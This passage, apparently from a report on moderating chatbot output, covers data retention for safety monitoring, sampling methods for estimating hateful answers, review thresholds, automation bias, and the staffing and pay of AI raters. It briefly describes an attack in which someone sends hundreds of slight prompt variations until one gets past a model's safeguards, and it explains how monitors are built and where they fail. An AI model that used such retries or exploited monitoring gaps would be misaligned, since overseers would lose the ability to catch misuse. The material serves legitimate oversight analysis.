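Almost all of the stored text is innocent, and some of it is very private. Users may not expect a stranger to read it, even for a good reason. A company may also have to keep text it promised to delete. In 2025 a court order in a dispute with *The New York Times* required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted or marked as temporary. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI held them in a separate system open only to a few legal and security staff. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, which means the company does not keep their prompts or answers after processing them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by suggesting an "AI privilege" like the confidentiality between patient and doctor.

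Businesses raised a related objection in 2026, after Anthropic began in June to require 30 days' data retention for its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including from customers who had zero data retention for older ones. Anthropic argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. The company expected the rule to be unpopular, and perhaps bad for business, but called it essential in a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Many regulated businesses found the rule hard to accept. Some would have had to tell all their customers that another company now held their data, and some work under laws that restrict who may see legal or medical material.

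OpenAI and Anthropic have since proposed ways to monitor exchanges without their employees reading them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that examines related exchanges together and reports only the category and severity of a problem to OpenAI. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar design. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, and alerts go to the customer's staff, so Anthropic's employees don't need to review anything. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers then have to staff the alert queue themselves.

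These designs largely resolve the complaint that a supplier's employees can read confidential text. They do not help people who object to any storage or automated inspection, and OpenAI's system does not cover ordinary ChatGPT users. OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after written notice. Its staff may then read text that its classifiers have flagged if OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

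Anthropic's new system looks for stolen login details and for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. None of these measures was designed for hate speech. A hateful answer is usually recognisable from a single exchange, so the need to find patterns across many requests is a weaker reason for keeping records in this case. The better reasons to keep ordinary answers are to investigate complaints and to find out what the filter misses.

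### Models that run on other people's machines

Monitoring is only possible if the text passes through a computer that the monitor controls. When someone downloads a model and runs it on a laptop or a private server, the prompts and answers never reach the developer, so the developer has no records to sample and cannot block an answer or replace a faulty version. The developer can train the model to refuse hateful requests, publish a guard model alongside it and forbid abuse in the licence. But the person running the model can retrain it, leave out the guard model or ignore the licence, and the developer may never find out.

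Cloud hosting is an intermediate case. Microsoft hosts some other companies' models and does not share prompts or outputs with those companies, so Microsoft can screen the traffic but they cannot. Contracts can change this. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, blocks requests to Claude Fable 5 unless the customer has agreed to share data with Anthropic, the model's provider. Anthropic can impose that condition because it has not released the model for download.

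Whoever runs the model is then responsible for checking its output. Microsoft tells customers that it has not evaluated open models from the Hugging Face library and that they should test any model's outputs themselves, including for hateful content. Some will not do so, and no company can count what a model such as Mistral-Instruct writes on private machines. A developer's figures on hateful output therefore cover only the traffic it can see.

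### Estimating how much hateful output there is

A company that can see its traffic still cannot read 10 million answers a day. A random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain no hateful ones. Reading only the answers flagged by a classifier would find some hateful ones, but reveal nothing about those the classifier missed.

The usual solution is to sample the flagged and unflagged answers separately, then weight each result by the size of its group:

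*p* = (*F*/*N*) × *p*₁ + (*U*/*N*) × *p*₂

Here *p* is the estimated prevalence, *N* is the total number of answers, *F* and *U* are the numbers of flagged and unflagged answers, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the hateful shares of the two samples.

In the running example, the fast classifier flags about 10,090 answers a day and passes about 9,989,910. Suppose people read 1,000 of the flagged answers, chosen at random, and find nine hateful ones. That rate of 0.9% implies about 91 hateful answers among all those flagged. They also read 10,000 of the unflagged answers and find no hateful ones. The formula then gives a prevalence of about 0.0009%, or 91 hateful answers a day.

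The weights greatly affect the estimate because reviewers read about one in ten of the flagged answers but only one in a thousand of the others. Someone who pooled the samples without weighting them would count nine hateful answers in 11,000 and wrongly conclude that the chatbot writes about 8,200 hateful answers a day.

The estimate of 91 hateful answers in the flagged group is uncertain because it is based on only nine cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 40 to 170. That is precise enough for many purposes, and reading more flagged answers would narrow it with a little more work. The number of hateful answers in the unflagged group is much harder to estimate.

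### Why a clean sample proves little

Unflagged answers may include hateful ones even if a random sample of 10,000 contains none. If a share *p* of the unflagged answers is hateful, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on *p* when a sample contains no hateful answers.

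For 10,000 answers the bound is 0.03%, so the classifier could be missing up to about 3,000 hateful answers a day among almost 10 million unflagged ones. The evidence is therefore consistent with a classifier that catches every hateful answer, but also with one that catches only 3% of them.

In the example, the classifier misses ten hateful answers. A sample of 10,000 unflagged answers would contain no hateful answers 99% of the time, but this would also happen 37% of the time if the classifier missed 1,000. A single hateful answer in the sample would also be hard to interpret, because it would raise the estimate for the unflagged group from zero to about 1,000 based on one reader's judgement of what may be a borderline text.

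Lowering the bound to 100 missed answers would require a clean sample of about 300,000 answers. Reading them would take people 2,500 hours, assuming 30 seconds per answer. The company could instead combine 30 daily samples of 10,000, but only if the system and its users stayed much the same all month.

A language model could also do the first reading, with people checking only the answers it flagged. At the price recorded for GPT-6 Sol in the tests described earlier, reading 300,000 short texts would cost about $350. But the resulting bound would cover only the kinds of hate that the model recognises, and the model may miss some of the same kinds as the original classifier. People would still have to read some answers that neither had flagged.

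Reviewers can also sample more heavily from unflagged answers that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be more common. These answers need their own weight in the formula, like the other groups. The rest of the traffic still needs sampling, because Holocaust denial written in a calm, scholarly tone might score close to zero.

Privacy rules determine who can keep and sample answers. Microsoft's human reviewers generally cannot open unflagged exchanges on Azure, so they can't measure what the classifiers miss. One of OpenAI's arrangements lets it keep a sample of requests as well as flagged content, but only for automated review. Google's reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, which could be used to estimate how much is missed if Google chose the chats at random. For most products, the deployer's own records are probably the best source, provided it has told its users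 about them.

### Alerts after an update

A company can notice a change without knowing the exact prevalence by comparing the rate of flagged answers before and after an update, and it can send an alert if the rate jumps. The dashboard described in Microsoft's *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)* shows block rates over time for hate and other categories. It also shows the severity of detected content, including content that the filter allowed, so a deployer might notice a rise in mild stereotypes before anything worse appears. Microsoft presents the block figures as a way to follow harmful requests from users, so a deployer who wants to learn about the model's behaviour should count blocked answers separately from blocked prompts.

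Which count the alert uses determines what it can detect. Suppose an update doubles the number of hateful answers in the running example from 100 to 200 a day. The fast classifier's flags rise only from about 10,090 to 10,180, because nearly all of them are false alarms. A daily count of that size varies by about 100 (roughly its square root) through chance alone, so the increase would not stand out. The number of answers flagged by both checks rises from about 286 to 371, while chance variation is only about 17, so an alert based on this count would catch the change in a day.

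Small deployers have a harder time telling a real rise in flags from chance. If a deployer sends 10,000 answers a day and an average of ten are flagged, chance alone would produce 15 or more flags about one day in twelve. The education company would have to compare whole weeks or set its alert for large jumps only.

Releasing an update to 5% of users first limits the harm and allows a comparison with everyone else over the same hours, so a news event that affects both groups is less likely to cause a false alarm. But with so few answers, it would take about a week to detect a doubling of hateful answers with reasonable confidence. A hundredfold increase would show up much sooner, because the small group would produce about 18 doubly flagged answers an hour instead of the usual fewer than one.

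Testing can catch some problems before any user sees a new version. In a workflow that Microsoft recommends, a change to the prompt triggers a test run, and the results can set off an alert. Because the test questions stay the same, a change in users' behaviour cannot explain a worse result. However, the test may not include the question that causes trouble.

Upgrading the classifier can also cause a jump in flags. The deployer can check for this by running a fixed set of old answers through the new classifier and comparing the scores with those on record. A deployer that keeps no answers would have to write some for this test.

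## Dividing decisions between software and human moderators

Software usually decides the clear cases, and people decide the uncertain ones. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describe how social media platforms typically do this with users' posts. The platform sets two score thresholds. Software removes posts above the higher one, leaves up posts below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person. A chatbot company can handle answers the same way, blocking or delivering them instead of removing them or leaving them up.

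For hate speech, the middle group can be very large. Park and colleagues cite X's transparency report for 2024, in which software alone handled only 0.25% of the posts flagged for hate.

### Which answers are worth a reviewer's time

The two thresholds depend on three costs. Let *m* be the cost of a miss (a hateful answer that reaches the user), *b* the cost of wrongly blocking an acceptable answer, and *r* the cost of a human review. If *p* is the probability that an answer is hateful, and the reviewer is always right, the company has three options:

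| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Deliver without review | *p* × *m* |
| Block without review | (1 − *p*) × *b* |
| Review, then decide | *r* |

Review is cheaper than delivery when *r* < *pm*, which means *p* > *r*/*m*. It is cheaper than blocking when *r* < (1 − *p*)*b*, which means *p* < 1 − *r*/*b*. Review therefore pays when

*r*/*m* < *p* < 1 − *r*/*b*.

With *m* = 100, *b* = 5 and *r* = 1, this review band runs from 0.01 to 0.80. The company should deliver text that is less than 1% likely to be hateful and block text that is more than 80% likely to be, both without human review.

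Only the ratios between the costs matter. If a review takes two minutes and the reviewer earns $20 an hour, it costs about 67 cents, so the example's costs work out to about $67 for a missed hateful answer and $3.30 for a wrong block. Nobody can measure the cost of a missed hateful answer, *m*. Doubling it would lower the bottom of the band to 0.005 but leave the top at 0.80, because the top depends only on *r* and *b*.

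The band disappears if reviews cost too much. Without reviewers, the company would switch from delivering to blocking at *p* = *b*/(*m* + *b*), here about 0.048. At that point either choice has an expected cost of about 4.8, so a review costing more than that would never be worthwhile.

To turn a classifier's score into *p*, the company can have people label a sample of answers with about the same score, such as 0.8, and use the fraction they label hateful.

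In the running example, the fast classifier flags 10,090 answers a day. As a group, these are 0.9% hateful, just below the band. The 286 answers that both checks flag are 30% hateful, well inside it. Delivering one of these 286 would cost 30 on average, blocking it 3.5 and reviewing it 1. At two minutes each, reviewing all 10,090 would take about 336 hours a day, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts, while reviewing the 286 would take under 10 hours.

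### When reviewers make mistakes

Human reviewers are not always right, and they often disagree. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook?*, recounts a 2023 case in which a Pakistani politician told parliament that public officials, including himself, should be hanged. Meta's software flagged a Facebook video of the speech 45 times as possible incitement. One reviewer found a violation and another found none. The company's policy experts then decided that the video broke no rule, and Meta's Oversight Board agreed.

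Suppose reviewers wrongly pass 10% of hateful answers and wrongly block 10% of acceptable ones. The expected cost of a review rises from *r* to

*r* + 0.1*pm* + 0.1(1 − *p*)*b*,

and the band shrinks to roughly 0.017 to 0.24. The top falls much further than the bottom rises, because a reviewer can now pass a hateful answer that the software would have blocked. The 286 doubly flagged answers, at 30% hateful, are now above the band. Reviewing one costs about 4.4 on average and blocking it still costs 3.5, so the company would do better to block them all, even though about 200 are harmless.

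Review can become worthwhile again if two people read each answer and a third decides when they disagree. The final error rate then falls from 10% to 2.8%, provided the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Each answer needs 2.18 readings on average, and the total expected cost is about 3.1, which is less than the cost of blocking. The benefit would be smaller if all three reviewers tended to misread the same kind of quotation.

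*Venire* (Koshy, 2024) describes a less labor-intensive version for online communities, in which software picks out cases where moderators are likely to disagree and sends them to a panel. In tests, the system made decisions more consistent and exposed disagreements that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. More consistent decisions are not necessarily more accurate, but a company that knows which answers divide its reviewers can at least assign extra reviewers to those answers.

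### When the queue fills

Reviewers also have limited time. Lykouris and Weng cite 2023 Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts a month per reviewer. Fixed thresholds don't adjust to reviewers' workload. A team that can read 300 answers a day can handle 286 daily flags, but if the faulty update described earlier raises that number to 371, the backlog grows by 71 a day. After two weeks, nearly 1,000 answers are waiting, which is more than three days' work.

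Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that adapts to the queue for human review. For each new post, the algorithm estimates the expected loss without review by taking the smaller of the losses from keeping and removing the post, then multiplying it by the time the post would stay in view. It also estimates the delay that another review would cause, based on how many similar posts are already waiting. The post joins the queue only if the expected loss, suitably weighted, is larger than the delay.

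A long queue raises *r*, because each new case delays the others. The example's review band narrows to 0.02–0.60 at *r* = 2 and to 0.04–0.20 at *r* = 4, so reviewers see only the cases where their judgement is most valuable.

Lykouris and Weng measured performance by average regret, the loss beyond that of an idealised system with the same reviewing capacity. Worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to the longest time a post stays in view under rules that rely only on software or only on people, but at most with the square root of that time under their rule. If posts stayed up 100 times as long, regret would rise about tenfold under their rule and at least a hundredfold under the others. In simulations, their rule also beat alternatives that ignored congestion.

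Their model assumes that reviewers are always right, so it does not solve the problem of mistakes. Reviewers' decisions also train the software, but only the posts they read get labels. The algorithm therefore reserves one place in the queue for a post whose label would help with future decisions, even if the post isn't urgent. A chatbot company has the same reason to review some answers that its thresholds would exclude.

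### How much checking is enough

In *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, Andersen and Maalej (2022) looked for the point at which more human checking stops being worthwhile. They ranked texts by how uncertain the classifier was and replaced its predictions with the correct labels, starting with the least certain. Accuracy rose quickly at first and then levelled off. They stopped where this method had the greatest advantage over checking the same number of randomly chosen texts.

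One of the three datasets consisted of Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The best classifier scored 94.1% on a version of F1 that equals accuracy for a two-way choice like this. Checking 23.9% of the comments raised the score to 99.37%. In a test set of 10,000, that means checking about 2,390 comments to correct about 527 mistakes. Checking the same number at random would have corrected about 141.

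The result is impressive but does not carry over to a large chatbot. Checking 23.9% of 10 million daily answers would take nearly 80,000 hours a day at two minutes each. The stopping point also ignores costs, so a company cannot use it to judge whether the last thousand checks were worth paying for. Andersen and Maalej assumed that people never err, and acknowledge that their method cannot find the classifier's high-confidence mistakes. A company can find those only by sampling the answers that look safe.

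### One day of Twitter

The most detailed evidence on how many people are needed to review hate speech comes from users' posts. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from one day in September 2022, collected about ten minutes after posting. They sampled 540,000 original tweets in eight languages and from four countries (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's hate policy. Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online.

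| Language | Share of tweets that were hateful | Hateful tweets gone after five months | Average precision of the best classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| French | 0.60% | 19.9% | 0.31 |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 23.2% | 0.02 |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 17.5% | 0.28 |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 22.4% | 0.08 |
| German | 0.25% | 16.2% | 0.12 |
| English | 0.19% | 25.9% | 0.11 |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 24.3% | 0.08 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 9.4% | 0.21 |

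Across the eight languages, 20.4% of hateful tweets were no longer available. This probably overstates Twitter's enforcement, because some users delete their own tweets. Account suspensions, which are certainly Twitter's doing, accounted for 8.6%. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets. After adjustment for other differences between tweets, being hateful raised the chance of removal by less than three percentage points, compared with 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. The removal rate for each language is based on between 32 and 181 hateful tweets, so the differences between languages could be due to chance.

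Average precision, like the AUPRC scores given earlier, is 1 for a perfect classifier. The researchers tested Perspective and popular open-source classifiers, and Perspective did best in all eight languages. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. Many false alarms were crude or aggressive tweets that did not attack a protected group.

The researchers also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a definition of hate speech and asked it to label each tweet as hateful or not. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but with very low precision. This may be partly because the prompt counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, whereas the human labellers looked for direct attacks or incitement. OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

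The classifiers were bad at identifying which tweets were hateful but fairly good at ranking them. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Tonneau and colleagues therefore simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by hatefulness and early engagement (likes, replies and shares), and people review the highest-ranked tweets first. They assumed that three people read each tweet and that each person reads 100 tweets an hour. At that rate, one full-time position is enough to review about 267 tweets a day.

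The researchers simulated the system with the staffing that X reported in 2023 and assigned 31% of it to hate speech. The simulated system prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over the six languages with staffing figures. This engagement fell meaningfully in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

German needed roughly 1,000 moderators for a large reduction, and Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a comparable one. Dividing the study's cost estimates for a target of 80% by the assumed wages and hours gives roughly 450 positions each for French and German and 1,100 for English. The total for all eight languages is 21,665, so the other five would take about nine-tenths of the staff. Arabic and Turkish are particularly expensive because the classifiers rank hate so poorly in those languages that moderators must read far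 more to find it. With one reader per tweet instead of three, the total falls to 7,222.

The full staff would cost an estimated 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or 1.3% for English alone. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, and that detection technology is not the main obstacle. The removal figures support this conclusion, since Twitter was evidently able to remove scams. The simulation is weaker evidence because it assumes that reviewers act correctly and in time, and because it uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to rank tweets and to measure success. A real team would see those figures only after many people had read the tweets.

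The staffing numbers do not apply directly to chatbots. If a chatbot's classifier ranked answers no better than these classifiers ranked tweets, reviewers would have to read 320,000 answers to find half of the 100 hateful answers a day, which would take more than 10,000 hours. The running example assumes a far better classifier, and the HateBench results do not show that detectors reach that level on live traffic. A private answer also has only one reader, so a company cannot use engagement to decide which answers to read first. The finding about languages probably does apply to chatbots. A company that divides its reviewers according to traffic will leave some languages almost unwatched if its classifier is weaker in them.

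### Reviewing before or after delivery

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* that on social media, automatic filters typically check posts before publication, and users' reports become important afterwards. A company whose bot posts in public can instead have a person approve flagged replies before they are published. If the bot writes 100,000 replies a day and the two checks flag them at the same rate as in the running example, only about three replies a day need approval, which takes about six minutes. The main drawback is delay, since a reply that waits overnight may arrive after the conversation has moved on, but almost all the other replies appear at once.

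In a private chat, the user is watching the screen, and even a two-minute wait would be intolerable for most purposes. The software has to deliver or block the answer by itself, and with the example's costs it should block anything more than 4.8% likely to be hateful. A person usually sees the exchange only later. (Some private uses are slower. An employee can approve an email that an AI system has drafted for a customer, for example.)

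Late review prevents less harm. If a share *f* of the harm has already occurred, a review can save at most (1 − *f*)*m*, and the bottom of the band rises to *r*/((1 − *f*)*m*). In the example, the bottom is 0.02 for a public post that has done half its damage. Removing the post is still worthwhile because new readers keep arriving. In a private chat, the only reader has already seen the answer, so *f* is close to 1 and review can do little about that harm. A reviewer can also reverse a wrong block, but by then the pupil has probably given up.

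Reviewing private chats after the fact is therefore useful mainly for finding a faulty system prompt or filter before it affects more users. A fault that affects many answers will show up in a sample of them, so the company may not need to read every flagged answer, but it does need to read some of them quickly. If a fault produces 100 extra hateful answers a day, users could receive up to 700 of them before a weekly review finds it.

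### When reviewers follow the software

A reviewer who merely confirms the software's verdict adds cost but no judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when corrections took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. A review screen that requires one click to confirm a verdict but a completed form to overrule it could therefore encourage mistakes.

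Sekwenz and colleagues tested two ways of presenting AI advice to 450 members of the public who were reporting illegal posts, including hate speech. Each participant saw a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose the provision of German law that an illegal post broke. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a reason, another saw AI arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no AI help. The researchers made the AI advice wrong on one of the two illegal posts.

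| Share of participants who chose correctly | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single suggestion | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The small difference when the AI was right could be due to chance, but the large difference when it was wrong could not. Taken at face value, the figures imply that a single suggestion produces more correct choices only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. In the queue of 286 doubly flagged answers, a "hateful" label would be right about 30% of the time. Mistakes were most harmful when the AI suggested a provision close to the right one. Weighing the arguments took somewhat longer, with a median of 236 seconds against 204.

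These participants were not professional moderators, and they were choosing between laws, which is harder than deciding whether a text is hateful. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some reason to expect better from professionals. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks that suited their expertise, and the evidence was much weaker under those conditions in the studies that did find bias. Many of the others used online workers with little reason to check the AI carefully. A moderator who has to meet a tight hourly target may behave more like those workers than like an expert.

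People can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026), 232 people judged whether conversations between humans and chatbots were toxic. All of them saw earlier judgements from one group of annotators. With only those judgements, they were right 49.8% of the time. Adding a strong model's direct prediction didn't help (48.2%), but pointing out relevant features that the earlier annotators tended to overlook raised accuracy to 60.9%. This experiment did use AI output, but it concerned toxicity in general, and the "right" answer was the majority view of a larger group of annotators.

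AI advice can also change which side reviewers favour. In *Power Echoes* (2026), 50 people moderated conflicts between parties of unequal power, some with AI suggestions and some without. The suggestions reduced or removed five of the biases the researchers had found in human moderation, but strengthened one and introduced another. These results are tentative because the study had so few participants.

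The experiments support showing reviewers the relevant evidence rather than a verdict. A company can also ask reviewers to decide before they see the software's verdict, and test them with answers whose correct label it already knows. Tonneau and colleagues tested their labellers this way. They hid four known examples of hate or other prohibited content in every batch of 2,500 tweets, and returned the whole batch if the labeller missed one. Hidden tests are especially useful when nearly everything in a queue is harmless, because a reviewer could approve every answer and still seem accurate. They also let the company estimate the error rates that determine its review band.

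### The case for replacing reviewers with models

The strongest arguments for replacing people are volume and price. Reviewing 1,000 short texts would cost about $1.18 with a model at the rate recorded for GPT-6 Sol in the tests described earlier, and about $667 with a person who earns $20 an hour and spends two minutes on each text. Vargas Penagos writes that the work can also traumatise moderators, and that critics of human decision-making regard people as slow, biased and inconsistent. Microsoft's abuse review already relies mostly on language models.

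The case against leaving decisions to software rests partly on accuracy. Vargas Penagos says that software struggles with context and culture, learns biases from data, and performs worse when new material differs from its training examples. Some of the older evidence is out of date, such as the informal tests Boicel (2024) described in *Using LLMs to Moderate Content*. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, gave a bare content warning for a Malcolm X quotation containing a slur but no warning for a cartoon caption with an anti-Chinese slur. Newer models are better, but GPT-6 Sol still makes many errors, with a macro-F1 of about 0.69 on real comments. Tonneau and colleagues argue that moderation without people leaves more hate online and removes more legitimate speech.

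Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being hateful. Under the cost formula, a free model that errs 10% of the time has an expected cost of about 3.4, all of it from mistakes. A person who errs 5% of the time has an expected cost of about 2.7, including the wage. If the person also errs 10% of the time, the cost rises to about 4.4 and the model is the better choice. The disagreement therefore depends less on the low price of models than on whether people are more accurate on the difficult answers that reach them. None of these studies compared the two on the same queue of flagged chatbot answers, where models may do worse than on ordinary text if they tend to make the same mistakes as the classifier.

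People can also do things that an accuracy score does not measure, such as stopping a failing system and explaining a decision to the person it affects. Their labels are also the company's main independent check on its software. A company without human reviewers would save their wages but have no reliable way to tell when the model had started making mistakes. A sensible compromise for a large chatbot would be to have a model read every flag, and have people read the cases where the model and classifier disagree, along with a random sample of the rest.

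## The people who review and report hateful output

A contractor who spots a hateful answer usually can't change the model that produced it, and the engineers who can may never see the answer. The table shows a typical division of the work. Companies differ, and in a small one the same person may do several of these jobs.

| Who | What they can usually see | What they can change | Whom they answer to |
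|---|---|---|---|
| Policy writers | Disputed cases, test results, complaints | The definition of a violation and the reviewers' instructions | The company's management |
| Safety engineers | The model, classifier scores, flagged text | Training, filters and thresholds | Often the executives who decide on releases |
| Employed investigators | Flagged exchanges | A user's or customer's access | Their employer |
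| Contract reviewers and data labellers | The exchange on their screen | Their own rating or label | The contractor that pays them |
| Deployers' own staff | Whatever records the deployer keeps | System prompt, sources, filter settings | The deployer |
| Users | Their own chats and public posts | Nothing directly, but they can report | Nobody |
| Outside groups | Public posts and answers to their own tests | Nothing directly, but they can publish | Their funders and members |

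Moderators of users' posts decide whether a post stays up, and their decisions take effect at once, while people who review a chatbot's answers mostly rate them to improve later versions of the software. Most research on these workers' health is about the moderators.

### Safety staff at xAI

xAI's safety team consisted of just two or three people for most of 2025, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin), a Washington Post report of February 2026. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. The figure comes from two people familiar with the company. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's detailed request for comment.

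The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so the figure leaves out other people who dealt with hateful output. A few senior leaders oversaw product safety and the model's behaviour, and three of them announced their departures in early December 2025. A separate "human data" team oversaw hundreds of "AI tutors", who label Grok's output to improve it.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, contrasts the two or three staff with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users, or about 28 million users for each of three people. The stronger objection to such a small team is that it has nobody to spare when two things go wrong at once. The ratio matters less because safety work does not grow in proportion to the number of users. The ratio is also not so different from that of a larger team, since ChatGPT has more than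 900 million users and a team of 50 at OpenAI would have about 18 million each.

Safety staff also need access to the people who can fix a fault. Siddiqui and colleagues report that X's safety teams had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact with their concerns. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders.

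xAI began recruiting more safety staff after Grok produced a wave of sexualised images in early 2026. One of the new jobs involves building models to detect and deal with abusive content. But the company also lost Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led its research and safety efforts, in February, according to Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*.

### Contractors who rate answers

In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) used leaked documents to reveal that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for an OpenAI programme called Project Lily. They read a user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, then rate and criticise a set of ChatGPT responses. They do not see usernames, but sometimes see a summary of the user's past chatbot use and possible location. OpenAI first runs software to remove personal details, but acknowledges that the software can miss some.

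The instructions for Project Lily contractors focus on whether responses are helpful, accurate and suitably warm. Contractors might come across a hateful answer and must escalate potential safety concerns, but searching for such answers is not their job, as OpenAI's safety reviews are separate. Anthropic also has people review chats from users who switch on the setting that allows it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*.

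Some OpenAI projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document described in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors have lost their jobs for using AI to do the rating. OpenAI has good reason to forbid this, since a contractor who submits a chatbot's rating no longer provides an independent check on the software.

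The best-documented reviewers of hateful and violent AI output work for GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates answers for Google. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a Guardian investigation based on interviews with ten current and former workers. One of them, Rachael Sawyer, started in 2024 and at first only occasionally had to flag violent or sexually explicit material from Gemini for removal. This later became her whole job, with about ten minutes for each task. Another rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, though she still had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each.

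Google says the ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", so a rater who marks an answer as hateful may never learn whether anyone acted on it.

GlobalLogic assigns the same case to more than one rater and holds a meeting if they disagree. One worker said the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answers. Such pressure undermines the main benefit of using several reviewers, which depends on them making mistakes independently. A company can preserve more of that benefit by using the ratings people gave before they talked.

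### When the rule changes

Raters also have to keep up with new rules. In April 2025, GlobalLogic gave them guidelines that did not count it as a safety violation when the model repeated hate speech it had not generated. Sawyer said that Gemini previously could not output racial slurs, but could now repeat one the user had typed. Google told The Guardian that its hate speech policies had not changed, but in December 2024 it had added an exception for content whose public benefit outweighs its harm, such as art or education.

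As Sawyer describes it, the rule depends on who used the word first. In the earlier history lesson, the chatbot quotes a slur that the pupil never typed, so a rater who applied the rule literally would mark the lesson as a violation unless the educational exception applied. The same rater would pass an answer that repeated a user's slur about a neighbour. According to Casilli's copy of the report, raters may not have the context they need to apply the exception.

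A change like this can also distort the statistics. If raters stop counting repeated slurs, the number of recorded violations falls even though the model's output hasn't changed. The company can check for this the same way it does after a classifier upgrade, by having people re-rate some old answers under the new rules.

### Pay and job security

GlobalLogic's pay started at $16 an hour for generalist raters and $21 for "super raters", who include teachers, writers and people with doctorates. At $16 an hour, a ten-minute task costs about $2.67 in wages, four times what the earlier example assumed for a review. With that cost and the example's other figures, human review would be worthwhile only for answers that are between 4% and 20% likely to be hateful. (The raters check much more than hate, so a simpler review should be cheaper.)

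Others earn less. Workers for Outlier, a platform for AI training tasks, estimated that they earned about $4 an hour in Portugal, under $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany, once they counted unpaid time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports these figures, which are individual estimates and may not be typical. Four current and former workers at Uber's AI training business said it paid more than their previous jobs of this kind. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours* (Bitter, 2026) also describes chaotic scheduling and unexplained dismissals.

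The jobs are insecure. GlobalLogic started with 25 super raters in 2023 and expanded to almost 2,000, but after layoffs in 2025 it had about 1,500 raters of both kinds, according to workers. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* notes that some of the cuts came during a dispute over working conditions. The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic had earlier restricted socialising at work, which stopped most conversations about organising.

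On September 12, 2025, xAI laid off at least 500 of its tutors. The cut reduced its annotation team from 1,500 people to about 1,000, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. xAI was to pay the tutors until their contracts ended on November 30, Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* reports. When asked about the layoffs, xAI pointed to a post saying it would increase its number of specialist tutors tenfold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators*. It wanted experts in fields including medicine and finance, who may improve Grok's answers on those subjects but are not obviously better than generalists at recognising hate.

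### Why reviewers need local knowledge

Translation can remove the evidence that a reviewer needs. If a translator replaces a contemptuous nickname for a group with the group's ordinary name, the sentence might read like plain criticism. Something similar happened when Park and colleagues tested HateBuffer, their tool for protecting moderators, on comments that included contemptuous Korean nicknames for feminists and for Chinese and Japanese people. When the tool hid or neutralised these nicknames, participants kept some comments that they later wanted to delete.

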